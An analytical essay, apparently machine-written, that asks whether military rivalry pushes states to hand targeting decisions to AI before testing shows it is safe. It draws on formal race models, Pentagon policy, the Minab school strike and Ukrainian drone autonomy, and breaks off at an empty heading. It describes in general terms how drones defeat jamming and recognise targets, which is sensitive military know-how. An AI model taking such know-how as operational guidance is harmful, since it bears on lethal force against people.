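# Will military competition push states to hand decisions to AI before it is safe?

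## What it means to hand a military decision to AI too early

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search video and radar for targets, to rank what they find, to guide weapons in the last seconds of flight and, increasingly, to draft military plans. Some of these uses only help a person decide, but others involve delegation, which means letting a machine make a decision, such as what to strike, that a person would otherwise make. Delegation is premature when it comes before testing has shown that the system works acceptably in the conditions where the force will use it. A common and plausible worry is that rivalry between states encourages premature delegation, since each side fears that the other will field such systems first. But armed forces also delegate because jamming cuts their radio links or because they are short of soldiers, and it takes some care to tell these causes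 apart.

### From finding a target to assessing the strike

Suppose a drone camera passes over a howitzer under a camouflage net at the edge of a village. Somebody has to settle several questions before anyone fires at it. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting manual, *JP 3-60* (2018), divides the work of hitting a target that turns up at short notice into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain. In plainer words, the force finds the target, identifies it, decides whether to strike, strikes, and assesses the result.

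Finding a target means noticing that something is there, and image-recognition software can do this by searching hours of video that no analyst has time to watch. Identifying it means establishing that the shape is a howitzer rather than a decoy or a tractor, that it belongs to the enemy, and exactly where it stands. Software can match the picture against radio intercepts and earlier images and attach a confidence score. A commander, often with a lawyer at hand, traditionally decides whether to strike, considering whether the gun is a lawful target, whether it is worth a munition, and who lives in the nearest house. Software can rank this gun against fifty others, recommend a weapon and estimate civilian casualties. Machines have guided the strikes themselves for decades. Afterwards someone has to establish whether the explosion destroyed the gun and what else it hit, and software can compare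 images from before and after.

AI output at an early step affects the later ones. If an AI labels an object in an image "howitzer, 94 percent" and nobody rechecks the image, a commander who approves the attack is basing much of that decision on the AI's label. According to Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, whose account GZERO Media (2026) summarized, AI has sped up the steps before an American strike so much that the ability to cross-check is eroding, although the US military maintains that commanders make every final decision.

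### A weapon, an adviser, a planner

States can delegate military decisions to AI in three ways. An autonomous weapon, once a person activates it, selects and engages targets without further human action. A decision-support system proposes targets or plans for a person to approve. AI may also plan or direct an operation, including which units attack which targets and in what order, while people monitor it.

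The Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software, is a decision-support system, which means it suggests targets and weapons for people to approve. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), citing senior officials, reports that the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons in the air and missile campaign that began on February 28, 2026. Because people approve the suggestions, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth could tell senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions", as CNN reported. That is the formal position, but whether it holds in practice depends on how carefully people review what Maven suggests. A reviewer who examines the evidence and sometimes refuses leaves the software to decide only which targets she sees. But if she approves a target too quickly, or with too little information, to catch the software's errors, the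 software has in effect chosen it. *Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), a policy paper addressed to Congress, sets a very low minimum for review, warning that operators can end up rubber-stamping if they don't have at least a few seconds to think. Legal scholars have been slow to examine this problem, and *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) points out that most of the debate has concerned autonomous weapons.

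AI that plans or directs operations is the least settled of the three. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that planners used to propose a kill chain to destroy a given target. Now they ask the software how best to attack a set of targets, and it builds the kill chains. Clark adds that ordinary planning brings together many people with different expertise who check one another, while the reasoning behind an AI plan is nearly impossible to inspect. In *Defining Autonomy*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that software which assigns targets to hundreds or thousands of drones should itself count as an autonomous weapon once it can select and engage targets without an operator. Ukraine's battle-management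 system, Delta, already fuses sensor feeds and coordinates drones. Bondar and Mande expect autonomous choice at this level, but they don't report that it is happening yet. The Pentagon seems to expect it too. It revised its targeting manual in April 2026 without publishing the text. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the new version includes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

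### Who selects the target

Much of the public debate borrows its definitions from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, "once activated, [it] can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous system is meant to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". The directive defines target selection as the "identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement".

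A weapon therefore counts as semi-autonomous as long as an operator chooses what it engages, even if much else is automated. It may search for and track targets, prioritize the ones the operator chose, time its own shot and steer itself to the target. Even a homing missile that locks on after launch qualifies, provided that crews fire it in a way that makes the seeker likely to find only the target they picked.

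In a semi-autonomous strike on the howitzer, a pilot sees it on a screen, marks it and sends the drone in. A jammer cuts the radio link with 400 metres to go, but the drone's software keeps tracking the marked gun and steers the drone into it. In an autonomous strike, an officer launches the drone towards that side of the village with an instruction to attack any artillery piece it recognizes. The drone finds the howitzer, classifies it and dives. The two drones could have the same airframe, explosive and recognition software, but if the object under the net was a tractor, only the pilot had a chance to notice.

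Real cases come close to both. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 raid on Russian airfields, in which operators chose the final target groups on their screens and the drones could carry on after losing the signal. Russia's V2U, a loitering munition (a drone that waits in the air for something to attack), reportedly detects, selects and attacks targets without an operator. How well it does this is unclear. CSIS says in one place that nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, though Russia is the closest, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

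Autonomous weapons are not new, and using one doesn't by itself prove that a state has handed over a decision too early. Israel's Harpy drone has hunted radar emitters since the early 1990s, and Just Security counts it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. A working radar emits a distinctive signal, and few civilians own one. A target such as "any armed man in this district" is far harder to recognize, and passing tests against radars is no evidence that a weapon can do it.

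The definition is also imprecise. Under Directive 3000.09, "a particular formation of enemy tanks" is a specific target group, but a particular model of tank is not. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for them one by one, because an operator selected the group but the drones would be identifying which tanks belonged to it.

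A military can also hand a decision to AI too early without buying anything new. Anduril, an American arms maker, sells a drone called the Altius that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that, in practice, an operator makes the final decision on each attack. Changing that takes an order or a software setting, which an outsider could not detect by counting drones.

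These definitions mostly do not cover planning and advisory software, because the directive exempts systems that are not weapons. The House Armed Services Committee wants to extend the directive to software that would "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force. The White House separately ordered a revision in June 2026.

### Safe for whom, and compared with what

No weapon is safe in the ordinary sense. Directive 3000.09 instead requires "reducing the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to acceptable levels", and it rules out interpreting this as minimizing risk by never engaging anything. Designers and testers must show that the system works "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries", meaning enemies who jam it, spoof it and use decoys. This standard is sensible, but someone still has to decide what level of risk is acceptable,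 and to whom.

A drone that attacks every armoured vehicle inside a marked box may be safe for the troops who launched it, since they know to stay out of the box, but a civilian driving a tractor inside it has no such warning. The directive's notion of an unintended engagement covers both friendly fire and unacceptable harm to civilians. It fits a crisis between two armed states less well. An air-defence system could fire on an ambiguous radar track exactly as its commanders had instructed, before either government could find out what the track was. Both countries would then be in more danger even though nothing had malfunctioned, and trials on a test range would be unlikely to reveal the problem.

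A decision to delegate to AI is better judged against what the force would otherwise do than against a perfect system. Every delegation is premature by the standard of perfection, and tired people looking at grainy video misidentify things too. Comparing the machine with the real alternative can favour it more than one might expect. Where jamming is heavy, a carefully piloted drone would lose its link and crash, so the alternative to an autonomous drone may be a salvo of artillery.

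Software with a lower error rate than human analysts can still make more errors in total if it proposes more targets. If analysts propose 100 targets a day and get 10 percent wrong, while software proposes 1,000 and gets 5 percent wrong, the software has half the error rate but produces 50 bad proposals a day instead of 10. It is an improvement per strike, but people living under the strikes might judge it by the number of errors per day.

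The remedy for handing over a decision too early depends on what has gone wrong. If a force fields a system that nobody has tested in relevant conditions, its error rate is unknown, and only more testing can establish it. If trials found defects and the force decided to accept them, it needs to repair the system or limit its use. If the software is sound but human approval is nominal, the force needs more reviewers or fewer targets. Improving the algorithm would not substitute for either unless it became good enough to need no checking.

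When a person only nominally approves the output of sound software, the military has in most cases still delegated the decision too early. The tests, if they were done properly, established that the software works acceptably when a careful person checks its output. Without that checking, the force is operating a different system that nobody has tested.

The bombing of a primary school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026, shows why the distinction matters. The strike killed more than 170 people, most of them students. Officials cited by the New York Times said investigators had found the United States responsible. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026), published on Opinio Juris, a blog for international lawyers, argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence behind the strike, but carried it into operations at great speed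 and left fewer opportunities to verify it. If this is right, someone with time to check the intelligence might have saved the school, whereas a better image classifier would not have.

### From a rival's threat to a skipped safeguard

The claim that competition causes premature delegation depends on four conditions, and it fails if any of them is missing. A state sees a threat in what a rival has or may soon have. It expects to gain an advantage by delegating. It has the money and organizational capacity to adopt the system. It then skips a safeguard to adopt the system sooner.

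Evidence for the first link is easy to find, at least in rhetoric. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs American legislators, connects US development of autonomous weapons with whether competitors choose to build them. Ross Coffman, a retired US lieutenant general, told the reporter Jeff Schogol that adversaries are developing weapons that detect movement and fire automatically. This link depends on what states believe about their rivals, so a mistaken belief can have the same effect as a true one.

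Militaries usually expect AI to save time and staff. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that a 20-person team using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed* calls time the most compelling measure of AI's value in targeting. But a force that measures only time won't learn whether it is hitting the right targets.

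Capacity depends partly on budgets. By the Brennan Center's count, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous weapons and related systems for 2026 alone, though money does not by itself produce trained units. On skipped safeguards, Eisner (2026) reported in October, in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, that American officials told congressional auditors that military AI projects do not always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines. This is evidence of a gap between rule and practice, but not yet evidence that a rival caused it.

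The last link is the most doubtful, because the others can hold without it. CSIS argues that Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine and that the United States cannot keep pace by deliberating. It therefore proposes starting experiments at once, in exercises that American forces control. Here fear of a rival is a reason to test earlier. Whether it also leads states to test less depends on how much they lose by delaying, which researchers have tried to work out with formal models of races.

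States can field AI too early for reasons other than military competition. A strike with a single small drone in Ukraine typically takes three to six people, by CSIS's count, so an army short of soldiers has reason to automate regardless of what its enemy is building. Jamming is another reason to automate, because it makes a remotely piloted drone useless when it is needed. Political leaders may also be enthusiastic about AI, and the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* warns of AI becoming the default answer to old and contested targeting problems. Just Security observes that contractors will often describe their products in whatever terms win the contract.

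Jamming is hard to classify because the enemy does it, so it could also count as competition. A useful test is to imagine the same enemy with the same jammers but no AI. If the army would still have fielded the self-guiding drone, jamming explains the step and a race in AI does not. Such drones should then appear first on the fronts where links fail most, and demand for them should fall if engineers found a link that nobody could jam. If the cause is a shortage of people, the army should automate the jobs that use the most crew, and the push to automate should ease when recruitment improves. Enthusiasm for AI tends to follow changes of minister, and it produces targets for AI use in payroll offices as well as in artillery units. When sellers are the cause, the contract will specify abilities that the system never showed in trials.

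Other signs that competition drove the decision are that it followed news of a rival's system, that the planning papers refer to that system, and that the waiver covers the particular test that was keeping the force from matching it. Public statements are weaker evidence, because a minister who wants a budget and a company that wants an order both have reason to mention China or Russia, whatever their actual motives.

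## How rivalry rewards fielding a system before it is ready

Even if a state buys weapons purely to protect itself, its neighbours may feel threatened and arm in response. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons, applies the idea to military AI in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He uses the political scientist Robert Jervis's definition, that many of the things a state does for its own security reduce the security of others.

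Another political scientist, Charles Glaser, pointed out that making a rival feel less safe isn't obviously bad, since the rival may also become easier to deter. But if the rival responds by arming too and the balance ends up where it began, both states have spent money for nothing and may have made war worse. Germany developed chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides then suffered from a weapon that gave neither army a significant advantage. Glaser also thinks arming is sometimes rational even when the rival will respond, so a security dilemma doesn't prove that restraint would have been wiser.

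A worried state can delegate more decisions to AI so that its forces react as fast as the enemy's machines. In 2016 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked what the United States would do if its competitors "go to Terminators" and the Terminators made faster decisions, even if they were bad ones. A worried state can also hurry a system into service by skipping tests. It can do the first without the second, since an air-defence system can be both extremely fast and thoroughly tested. The formal models of races are about hurrying systems into service.

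### A race that punishes caution

The best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). The paper is about teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, but it presents the model as applying to any technology race in which finishing first brings a large advantage. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the model gives it a score of c − s, the simplest form of the trade-off between safety and performance. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

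A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster when e is 1. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a ceiling, µ. If µ is low, capability hardly matters and the way to win is to drop precautions.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable anybody is, themselves included. If one of n teams trims its safety by a sliver, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × se/µ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster, at an expected cost of ε/n. Teams keep trimming until the gain equals the cost, which happens at

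s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two bitter enemies (e = 1) and µ = 1, each team settles on a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. Both would prefer a safer race, but neither can gain by being more careful alone.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2, meaning that skill can count for up to twice as much as dropping every precaution:

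| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of the teams' capabilities increases the danger because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. When the teams can see one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by e, the enmity between the teams. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival (e = 1) therefore accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster. More teams usually increase the danger too, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. A larger field then makes a strong winner more likely, and strong teams have less reason to gamble.

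### Luck, laggards and the missile gap

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption because research involves luck. They add a quantity called decisiveness, which sets how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. By their formula, a state that is half a unit ahead wins 62 percent of the time if decisiveness is 1, and more than 99 percent of the time if it is 10. Risk generally rises with decisiveness. When a small lead barely improves a state's chance of winning, the state gains little by cutting corners, so it stays careful.

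Luck also affects whether openness is safer than secrecy. Openness leads two states to compete less if it shows them that they are far apart, but both cut corners on safety if it shows that they are nearly level. How much they cut depends on how far a small lead improves the odds of winning. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, openness is safer than secrecy until decisiveness reaches about 6, where a half-unit lead wins roughly 95 percent of the time.

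The missile gap is a historical example of a state overrating its rival. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States built its own missiles quickly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles, compared with its own 40.

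The episode supports the model less well than it first appears to. It shows that fear led a state to build too many missiles, but not that the state built them carelessly. A false belief may also have started the build-up, but the United States kept building after it discovered the mistake in 1961, and had produced more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), models a race in which the states can wait. In each period, a state can wait, field a modest version of the technology that its engineers understand well, or field the most powerful version they can build. Waiting gives the engineers a chance to learn more, and at the highest level of knowledge the technology is safe. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1. Losing the race lowers a state's payoff by e, which is always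 less than 1, so both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

In this model, whether a close race is the most dangerous kind depends on the state that is behind. The laggard waits if enmity is moderate, or if it is so weak that a gamble would probably fail, and the danger then grows as it catches up. If enmity is high and its inferior technology has a decent chance of working, it gambles at once, because it would probably lose if it waited. The leader may then hurry too, to finish before the laggard causes a disaster. In that situation the danger falls if the laggard catches up, because it can then get the same performance from a version it understands better. Stafford and colleagues report that these results hold with three states, and when an accident harms only the state that fielded the system.

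Making a technology safer can also make disaster more likely. In one modeled case, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If fielding the most powerful version carries more than about a 20 percent chance of disaster per attempt, both states hold back until the state that is behind has caught up, and then field only the modest version. Below about 17 percent, both field the most powerful version they have at every stage. Reducing the risk per attempt from 21 percent to 16 percent would therefore raise the overall chance of disaster, though further reductions would lower it.

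None of these models describes a drone's recognition software very well. Fielding such software doesn't end the rivalry between two states, and if the software mistakes tractors for howitzers, the harm falls mostly on people near the tractors. Both sides' systems are also in use at once, so the loser's mistakes count as well as the winner's. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that both states are less careful when this is the case, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution.

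### Who pays when the system fails

A simpler example, with invented numbers, is closer to the choice a defence ministry faces. Two rival states have each built a targeting system, and each can test it fully or field it early. If only one fields early, it gains 10 points and the other loses 10. If both do, the advantages cancel. An untested system has a 22 percent chance of failing badly, and the state that fielded it loses 40 points if it does, so the expected loss is 0.22 × 40 = 8.8 points. Full testing removes that risk.

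Each state does better by fielding early, whatever the other does, because the gain of 10 exceeds the loss of 8.8. Both therefore field early and end up at −8.8, although each would have ended up at 0 if both had tested first.

This assumes that a system delivers its full advantage even when it fails, which is odd, because a drone that attacks tractors instead of howitzers doesn't provide that advantage. If a failed system delivers nothing, the expected gain from going first is 10 × 0.78 = 7.8. That is less than 8.8, so each state does better by testing, even if its rival doesn't test.

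If half of the harm instead falls on third parties, such as civilians in a country where the two states are fighting, the expected harm to the state itself drops to 4.4, and fielding early is again the better choice. A state that kept testing while its rival fielded would lose 7.8, but it would lose only 4.4 if it fielded early too. Both states therefore field early, and each system causes another 4.4 of expected harm to third parties.

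| Assumption | Expected gain from going first | Expected cost to the state | Better choice | Result for each state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A failed system keeps its advantage | 10 | 8.8 | Field early | −8.8 |
| A failed system gives no advantage | 7.8 | 8.8 | Test | 0 |
| The same, but others bear half the harm | 7.8 | 4.4 | Field early | −4.4 |

Commanders want weapons that work, and this restrains them from fielding a system early even when they care nothing for anyone else. But small changes to these numbers remove that restraint. Any one of three is enough to make fielding early the better choice: a little over 11 percent of the harm falls on other people, going first is worth 12 points instead of 10, or the chance of failure is below 20 percent. A state that hasn't tested its system doesn't know the chance of failure. If its programme office optimistically guesses 15 percent, it will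 conclude that it can skip the tests that would have shown the figure to be 22.

One would therefore expect armed forces to be stricter about systems that might fire on their own troops or fail in combat than about systems that might misidentify civilians. But the share of the harm that falls on others isn't fixed. A state that bombs a school, as the United States reportedly did in Minab, may itself lose support at home and abroad.

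There is some evidence of this restraint. President Trump's national security memorandum on AI makes it a term of the contract that systems be reliable, robust beyond the conditions they were built for, and controllable, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. Scharre also sees strong institutional reasons for armed forces to want robust equipment, but he adds that they tolerate many accidents. Between 2006 and 2020, accidents killed more than 5,000 American service members, nearly a third of all deaths in the force.

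The V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, shows how the restraint can fail even when all the harm falls on the force itself. Under schedule pressure, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of vortex ring state, a dangerous airflow condition that caused a crash in April 2000, killing 19 service members. The programme manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests. The example above treats each state as a single actor that weighs its own gains and losses, but in the V-22 programme the people who had to meet the deadline were not the people who had to fly in the aircraft, so this could happen even without a rival close behind.

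### Whether there is an arms race

Scharre does not think that military AI is an arms race. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, in which rivalry drives two states of comparable strength to increase their military spending abnormally fast. Wallace put ordinary growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 percent, sometimes as much as 25. Bloomberg Government estimated that American defence spending on AI research and development was $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for 2026, but that figure covers different things, and the spending would meet Wallace's test only if it pushed up the whole defence budget.

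Scharre seems to be right about spending. But spending is a poor measure of haste, since skipping a test saves money. He worries that a government which believes it is in a race will accept risks it would otherwise refuse, and will field systems prone to accidents. He therefore advises governments not to talk about an "AI arms race", in case their rivals respond by cutting corners too. In his view, slow procurement does not prevent this haste. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from conception to operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

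Scharre told the 80,000 Hours podcast in October 2025 that AI made up roughly 1 percent of the American defence budget, and he called the rivalry with China an "adoption competition". He said that working out how to use a technology, as armies once had to do with the tank, matters more than getting it first or having the best version. If he is right, decisiveness in Emery-Xu and colleagues' sense is low, and a state gains little by fielding a system a few months early with its tests unfinished.

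Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, takes the opposite view. His AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's new name for the Defense Department, was issued as a memorandum on January 9. In it he wrote that "speed wins", referred to an "AI arms race", and told the department to treat moving too slowly as a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment". He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, and set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not in statute. He also wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks".

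Scharre warned of something close to this five years earlier. A senior official says there is a race and, in the same document, tells his staff to remove testing as an obstacle. An Inkstick opinion piece, *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, argues that the department now measures success by the rate of adoption instead of reliability. This criticism is a little unfair, because Hegseth also ordered measures of "mission impact", but the monthly reports do focus on how fast projects deploy.

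It is harder to say that a rival caused any of this. The memorandum mentions adversaries in general, but its unclassified text doesn't name China or any Chinese system. Hegseth writes that the pace of commercial innovation in America's private sector fuels the race, and that the United States is ahead. A state might write this way because it fears being overtaken, or because an official who dislikes bureaucracy sees the race as a good argument against it. The authority to waive tests also doesn't show that anyone has waived one, let alone done so to match a particular Chinese system.

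### The race as a pretext

Some critics think talk of a race is mainly an excuse. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, write of a "purported" arms race with China. They argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organizations use the race to justify abandoning the risk thresholds that engineers have long applied to dangerous systems.

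Khlaaf and Myers West draw their argument from the Cold War. During the arms race with the Soviet Union, Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, developed early methods for deciding how much risk from nuclear technology was acceptable. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. He held that in a democracy technical experts should measure a risk and society should decide whether to accept it. If a real arms race didn't require the United States to give up safety thresholds, Khlaaf and Myers West see no reason why a doubtful one should. They add that unreliable AI would give adversaries weaknesses to exploit, so lowering standards to beat China could leave the United States worse off against China.

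The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, an account of a debate between two teams, contains the opposing case. The team in favour of acceleration argued that falling behind technologically is the most dangerous risk, and that the first state to gain a decisive advantage could deter everyone else. On this view, an imperfect strategy now is better than a perfect one later. Their opponents agreed that the United States should develop AI quickly, but doubted that racing would increase safety and feared that it could lead to escalation.

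Khlaaf and Myers West don't address a weakness in Starr's example. A regulator that delays a power station makes people wait longer for electricity, whereas an army that delays a weapon during a war may lose soldiers while it waits. Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as a standard for AI, arguing that AI fails in different and less predictable ways. That is a good reason to test for those failures, but a weaker reason to ignore how tired analysts would have done the same work.

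But to justify acceleration, its supporters would have to show for each system that a delay of some months would lose a state a decisive advantage. This is plausible for a few technologies, perhaps including AI that can greatly speed up its own development, but much less so for software that ranks targets, where a state that is six months late loses only six months of use. Even where speed matters, testing isn't necessarily the thing to cut. Hegseth's own list of blockers includes contracting, hiring and data sharing, and a department could speed up all three without fielding anything untested.

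Khlaaf and Myers West's argument doesn't depend much on whether the people who talk of a race are sincere. A company that sells AI to the Pentagon may believe in the race and also profit from that belief. The charge would be stronger if a defence department kept waiving tests after learning that its rival was further behind than it had thought, much as the United States kept building missiles after 1961.

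### What Washington and Beijing know of each other

The models assume that states know either nothing about a rival's capability or exactly what it is. Real governments have to guess, and AI makes guessing harder. As Scharre told Rodriguez, a state can count a rival's ships and tanks, but it may have no way to find out whose swarming software is better without fighting.

Project Ploughshares' *DeepSeek and the reality check for military AI* says that until early 2025, most analysts of military AI believed the United States was several years ahead of China. Then in January the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that it said rivalled OpenAI's and had cost only $6 million. Investors sold AI shares, wiping out nearly $1 trillion of market value. The $6 million turned out to cover only the marginal cost of training, not chips, buildings or salaries. DeepSeek had also relied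 on advanced American chips, some of which export controls had since barred it from buying. American observers had apparently underestimated Chinese AI, and some then believed that a Chinese company had caught up more cheaply than it really had.

R1 is a commercial product, however, and is weak evidence of what the Chinese armed forces have in service. Project Ploughshares, a Canadian disarmament group, reports that Chinese military analysts claim DeepSeek's models can already perform many military functions. That is some evidence of interest, but an analyst can make such a claim after trying a model at a desk. The claim doesn't show whether any Chinese unit relies on one of these models, or how anyone tested it. If the competition really is over adoption, American planners most need to know these two things, and they can't learn them from a model's test scores.

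In 80,000 Hours' *Inside the Biden admin's AI Policy approach*, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said he fears that the Pentagon's bureaucracy holds back the adoption of AI while China's People's Liberation Army moves ahead. He may be right, but an official in Washington sees every delay in his own department and mostly the announcements and parades of the other side. A Chinese official looking at the United States has the same problem, so each could sincerely conclude that the other is moving faster.

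The best recent evidence that Americans overrate China concerns China's aims, not its weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds no clear sign in China's public statements or actions that it is racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", and notes that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. The United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

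The two states could still be competing over weapons, since a government with no interest in superintelligence might be buying autonomous drones as fast as it can. A secret programme would also leave few public signs, although Rendall and colleagues point out that neither country shows the level of secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. They warn that China may start to race if it comes to believe the American story.

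There is less evidence about how Beijing rates American military AI. Chinese planners have almost certainly seen the public statements, which would encourage a high estimate. Hegseth's memorandum shows that the United States believes it is ahead, intends to go faster and regards testing as an obstacle. A cautious Chinese officer would probably take all of that at face value. But he couldn't learn from the memorandum how many of the seven projects it announces have produced anything that works, or whether the Barrier Removal Board has ever waived a test.

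## Jamming, speed and manpower: what the war in Ukraine shows

If competition pushes states anywhere to hand decisions to AI before it is safe, it should do so in the war in Ukraine. Russia and Ukraine recover each other's drones and take them apart, while Washington and Beijing have to guess at each other's military AI. An enemy can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study based on dozens of interviews. Both armies also lose men and ground while they wait for a new weapon.

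Some writers, including McAuliffe (2026) in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, think military competition has already pushed states to hand decisions to AI before it is safe. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) uses the war to illustrate competitive pressure, because both sides rapidly increased their production and use of drones despite international talks on governing weapons. But an army can use more drones without letting them choose targets.

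### What a jammer does, and how software answers it

The typical drone of this war is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers into a target using video from its camera. A jammer drowns out the pilot's commands or the satellite navigation signal by broadcasting powerful noise on the same frequencies. Russian units place portable jammers around valuable equipment, each covering a radius of 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot loses control during the final approach. Larger jammers cover much wider areas, and Ukraine's own jammers often bring down Ukrainian drones too. Hills can also block the signal. Even on a good link, the signal can lag by two or three seconds, which makes it hard to hit a moving truck.

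Terminal guidance software flies the drone over the last stretch to its target. The pilot finds a truck on the screen and flips a switch, and the software puts a box around the truck and flies the drone into it. In the module that CSIS saw from The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, one algorithm tracks the truck, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the truck's outline. The drone is semi-autonomous in the Pentagon's sense because the pilot chooses the target and the software controls only the path from lock-on to impact. But if the link drops and the pilot then realizes that the truck is an ambulance, he can't call the drone off.

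A simpler function gets the drone through a jammed zone on the way to its target. With the VGI-9, another widely used Ukrainian system, the pilot can switch on a kind of cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until the signal returns, but plays no part in decisions about the target.

Automatic target recognition software searches the video for shapes it has learned and marks them for the pilot. ZIR, a Ukrainian kit the size of a bar of soap, distinguishes infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks, and detects them from about a kilometre away. The software classifies the objects, and the pilot chooses among those it has marked. In October 2026 a user told Radio Svoboda's Vasyl Martyshchenko that the AI detects a target from a kilometre away and puts a square on it, when the pilot may not even see it. If the pilot accepts a target he can't make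 out, his approval is only nominal.

To navigate without satellite signals, the drone's computer works out its position by comparing what the camera sees with stored satellite images and terrain data, then corrects the drone's course. Ukraine's long-range drones need this to cross a strip of jammers about 60 km wide along the border, and they often follow more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid air defences. People choose the refinery and plan the route. With the Lyutyi, the drone used in many of the refinery strikes, a person mostly flies the final approach as well.

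Combining these functions and removing the pilot's choice would create an autonomous weapon, and the technical step is small. ZIR's makers are working on a version that would fly to a zone, find a target there and attack it without any communication.

### What a $300 module buys

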